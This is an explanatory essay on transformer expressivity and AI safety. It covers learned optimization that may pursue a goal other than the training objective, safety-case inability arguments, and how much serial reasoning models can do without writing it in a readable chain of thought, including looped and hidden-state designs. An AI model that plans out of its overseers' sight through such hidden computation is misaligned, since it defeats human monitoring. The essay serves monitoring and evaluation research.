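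A break could also be upward. Cotra points out that people usually divide a project lasting months into shorter pieces. If AI agents could do this well enough, those that reliably handle 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They added that disagreement about the shape of the curve leads to vastly different predictions.

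Without a theory, forecasters can detect a break in the trend only after it happens. If the doubling time went back from 3.6 months to 7, it would take more than seven months for the time horizon to fall to half of what the faster trend predicts, and METR's estimates for individual models are often uncertain by a factor of two.

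## Where do expressivity results help in judging danger?

One worry about AI concerns how a network produces its behavior as well as what it can do. In learned optimization, a trained network itself searches for ways to reach a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an explicit objective. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through weights. The network it produces could be one too, and might then pursue a different objective from the one used in training. For example, suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and developers won't see the difference until it enters a maze with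 blue doors and other red objects.

### Algorithms that training can reach

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the algorithms a model can represent from those that training is likely to reach. Gradient descent makes small local changes, so it reaches an algorithm only if performance improves at almost every step along the way. A search procedure may be useless until most of it is in place, in which case gradient descent won't reach it. More expressive models can represent more search algorithms, and a model that can store intermediate results has more time to run them. But expressivity alone doesn't make a model an optimizer, since even the largest lookup table isn't one.

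A toy model in the paper describes when training would favor search. Suppose one unit of search ability, which the network can use in every situation, takes 1,000 units of training effort. If that effort goes into fixed habits instead, it must be divided among all the situations the network may face. With 100 situations, each gets 10 units, which is more than the one unit search would provide, so habits are better. With 10,000 situations, each gets only 0.1 units, so search is better. The model assumes that every situation needs completely different behavior, which Hubinger and colleagues admit is a questionable simplification.

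Unlike this argument, a popular explanation of the paper used a universality theorem. The LessWrong explainer *Inner alignment* originally said that some neural networks will implement search algorithms because neural networks are universal function approximators. A commenter objected that functions are not algorithms, since a large enough lookup table can approximate any function without searching. The author agreed and added that the proof he knew relied on brute force, using large networks, so it was no evidence that weights that implement search algorithms exist. He removed the theorem from the post and asked readers for better evidence.

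The Turing machine constructions reproduce an algorithm's steps as well as its outputs, so with the right weights and a long enough chain of thought, a transformer can run any search that a computer can. They don't show whether training would find those weights.

### A construction that researchers looked for in trained models

Researchers have checked what training produces for one simple kind of optimization. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues (2022) constructed weights that make a linear attention layer perform a step of gradient descent on examples in the prompt. A linear attention layer leaves out softmax and uses the match scores directly as attention weights.

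Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the model has to predict the value for 4. The rule is y = 2x, so the answer is 8.

1. Gradient descent starts with the guess y = wx and w = 0. One step on half the average squared error, with a step size of 0.1, changes w to 0.1 × (1×2 + 2×4 + 3×6)/3, or about 0.93. The prediction for 4 is then 3.73.
2. The attention layer multiplies the new input, 4, by each earlier input, which gives match scores of 4, 8 and 12. It uses them to weight the values 2, 4 and 6, and the sum is 112. Multiplying by 0.1/3 gives 3.73 again.
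3. The layer also subtracts the current prediction from the value in each example. A second layer then works on what is left over, and the prediction rises to 5.72, just as it would after a second step of gradient descent.

Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on problems of this kind. After correcting for the fact that different weights can produce the same layer, they found that the learned weights matched the construction. Models with several layers learned a variant that adjusts for the spread of the inputs and gets closer to the answer in fewer steps. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that no weights for a single linear attention layer do better than the construction on random linear problems, which helps explain why training arrived at it.

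It is much less clear that large language models do the same. According to *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (2025), one group claimed early on that transformers implicitly fine-tune themselves when they read examples. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi tested this on LLaMA-7B, which was trained on ordinary text. They compared putting examples in the prompt with running gradient descent on the same examples. The two methods changed the model's output probabilities differently and differed in how much the order of the examples mattered. Gilad Deutch and colleagues found that untrained models scored about as high as trained ones on earlier measures of similarity to gradient descent, even though they can't learn from a prompt.

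The construction was useful because it showed researchers exactly what to look for in trained weights. But even where they found it, the network was only fitting a line to a few points. Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that search through plans, and finding the construction in a network trained on linear problems is little evidence about such networks.

### Can a proof show that a system is unable to cause harm?

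A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide these arguments into four categories: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures are strong enough to prevent one, the system can be trusted despite being able to cause harm, or credible AI advisors judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, which would stop working once models crossed the thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

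OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", the highest threshold OpenAI uses. Given suitable tools, Astra can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it. A safety case for Astra therefore can't rely on it being unable to carry out cyberattacks.

For abilities that models still lack, a limit proof is stronger evidence than a failed test, which shows only that nobody has elicited the ability yet. The proof covers every setting of the weights, so fine-tuning can't overturn it while the architecture stays the same. But it only helps if it also covers the system that people will use.

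| What the proof has to cover | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Real precision | Parity is impossible at great lengths with a fixed number of bits, but possible if the bits grow with log n |
| Written steps | GPT-5 failed at graph reachability with reasoning off and solved it with reasoning on |
| Tools | A model that can run Python passes the task to a short program |
| Memory | Saved notes let the system continue after its context window is full |
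| Later fine-tuning | Training can teach a model to write steps or call tools, and anyone who has the weights can add layers |

The proof must also apply at realistic input lengths and to typical cases. A proof that a single forward pass can't do a task may show only that every network fails on some inputs. A good network could still succeed on almost all inputs, and an attacker doesn't need a method that works on every program.

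A proof that accounts for a model's tools and memory can rule out very little that an attacker would want, because the only limits left are those that apply to all computers. Those limits haven't prevented people from breaking into systems. For most dangerous capabilities, an argument that a model lacks the capability therefore has to rely on tests.

### How much can a model work out without writing?

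Limit proofs are more useful for the narrower question of how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing it down. Reasoning is serial if each step depends on the result of the previous one. A bound on unwritten reasoning also limits how long a plan can get before some of it has to appear in text. This matters because people can read a chain of thought but can't yet reliably read a network's internal vectors.

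*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach. Such a circuit can compute a model's forward pass, so if the model's chain of thought is replaced with filler, its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

Their main test resembles the cup problem. The input is a list of shuffles of five objects, and the answer is their combined effect. The test uses only the 60 shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce, so a guess is right one time in 60. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no forward pass does noticeably better than guessing once the list is long enough. The researchers trained small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Those that wrote the running result after each shuffle solved lists of every length, but did no better than guessing when the researchers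 erased the chain. Transformers trained without a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. Transformers with more layers could handle longer lists before this happened.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of math problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain didn't lower accuracy, while shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. This shows that the models relied on what they had written, but not that they had to, because nobody knows whether those problems are beyond what the models could solve without a chain.

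Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of simple operations in a particular model between one readable token and the next. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 steps. The count is at most 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and at most 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps for the smallest model.

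These numbers are much too high to rule out particular tasks at realistic lengths. For example, combining a million shuffles in pairs takes only 20 rounds. Researchers have to test trained models to find out how much of the permitted depth they use.

In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt had models answer easy math problems immediately and calculated their time horizons by METR's method. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every nine months. At that rate, they would reach an hour in about three years. The longest horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours, on software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, and Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long Greenblatt's problems would take humans.

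A smaller-scale test found that models could do far less reasoning without writing it out. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes questions where the model must look up one fact to know which fact to look up next. For example, a text might give Ann's birth year and say that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model has to give Bob's birth year. Transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about half of these questions correctly. Most of their advantage over smaller models disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. One attention layer can perform a lookup, so a few layers are enough to represent the solution, and the limit on what transformers can express therefore does not explain these models' failures.

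Timing may be part of the problem. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that many failures occur because the network completes the first lookup too late. Researchers corrected some of these errors by copying a result from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the layers in between could use it.

### Loops and hidden notes

A looped transformer does something similar by design. It passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that if a circuit of depth d can compute the block, a circuit of depth r × d can compute r loops. When r is fixed, the forward pass still has constant depth. If r grows with log n, the limits on a single forward pass no longer apply in the same way. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped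 Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that such a transformer can solve graph connectivity without a chain of thought. It can also recognize every pattern that a machine with finitely many states can check, so it can track five cups.

Other designs pass hidden results from one token to the next. The *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) feeds the top layer's vector back into the network at the next step, along with the token. The hidden computation can then continue across the whole response without the model putting the results into words.

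Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for the depth of an ordinary transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of S tokens:

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

They round the logarithms up and allow more powerful operations than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do, so the numbers in the two papers aren't comparable. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical model with 100 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens.

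| Design | Longest unwritten computation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, immediate answer | 8,900 |
| Ordinary model, 10,000 written reasoning tokens | 8,900 |
| All layers looped four times | 35,600 |
| 10,000 hidden reasoning steps | 89,000,000 |

Among open models with a written chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly for years. Developers have made models reason for longer mainly by letting them write more.

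That may be starting to change. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that OpenAI had used looping, a technique that can cut computing costs considerably, in part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had limited its use of looping and that its frontier models were within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models.

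The post *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, on Sebastian Raschka's website, argues that looping adds hidden computation just as adding ordinary layers or making a model larger does. This is right for a few loops. But extra layers require more weights, while loops reuse the same ones, so it is much easier to increase depth tenfold by looping.

Extra depth can raise the limit on what a model can compute, but a trained model won't necessarily use it. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) mentions an analysis of one looped language model in which additional loops brought only marginal gains. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports mixed evidence that looped models carry out a hidden chain of thought. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, a model that replaces written reasoning with a few hidden vectors. The researchers could see the intermediate results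 in those vectors on problems with two or three steps, but could not find a complete chain of them on problems with four or more.

### Choosing tasks and deciding when to test again

Testers can use the theory to choose good tasks for measuring unwritten reasoning. Lists of shuffles work well because testers can make them as long as they like, generate new ones at random so that memorized answers don't help, and calculate the right answer automatically. They can then compare models by the length at which accuracy collapses.

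Two controls would help in interpreting a failure. One is to let the model write out its steps. If it still fails, it may not have understood the task, and the failure isn't evidence about depth. The other is a similar task in which order doesn't matter, such as adding up turns of a dial with 60 positions. A guess is again right one time in 60, but a single forward pass can represent the solution at any length. A model that fails on the dial as early as on the shuffles is probably failing for some reason other than the limit on depth.

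Solving such puzzles is not dangerous in itself, so testers also need realistic tasks with the same structure. For example, they could ask a model to answer immediately whether an attacker's input can reach a sensitive function through 2, 4, 8 or 16 intermediate functions. If the number of calls a model can follow this way rises sharply between versions, the newer version can do more of an attack's planning without writing it down.

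Developers can calculate depth before training, because it depends on the model's design and not on what the model learns. They can therefore plan new tests as soon as they decide to add loops, hidden reasoning steps, memories that aren't stored as text, or agents that exchange internal vectors. However, Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to a flaw in their definition of depth, since the figure comes from long chains of operations that involve very little computation.

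Some changes in training also call for new tests even though they don't change the model's depth. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of training a model to do several steps of its written reasoning within one forward pass. This training brings the model closer to the limit on what it can compute in one pass, but doesn't raise that limit.
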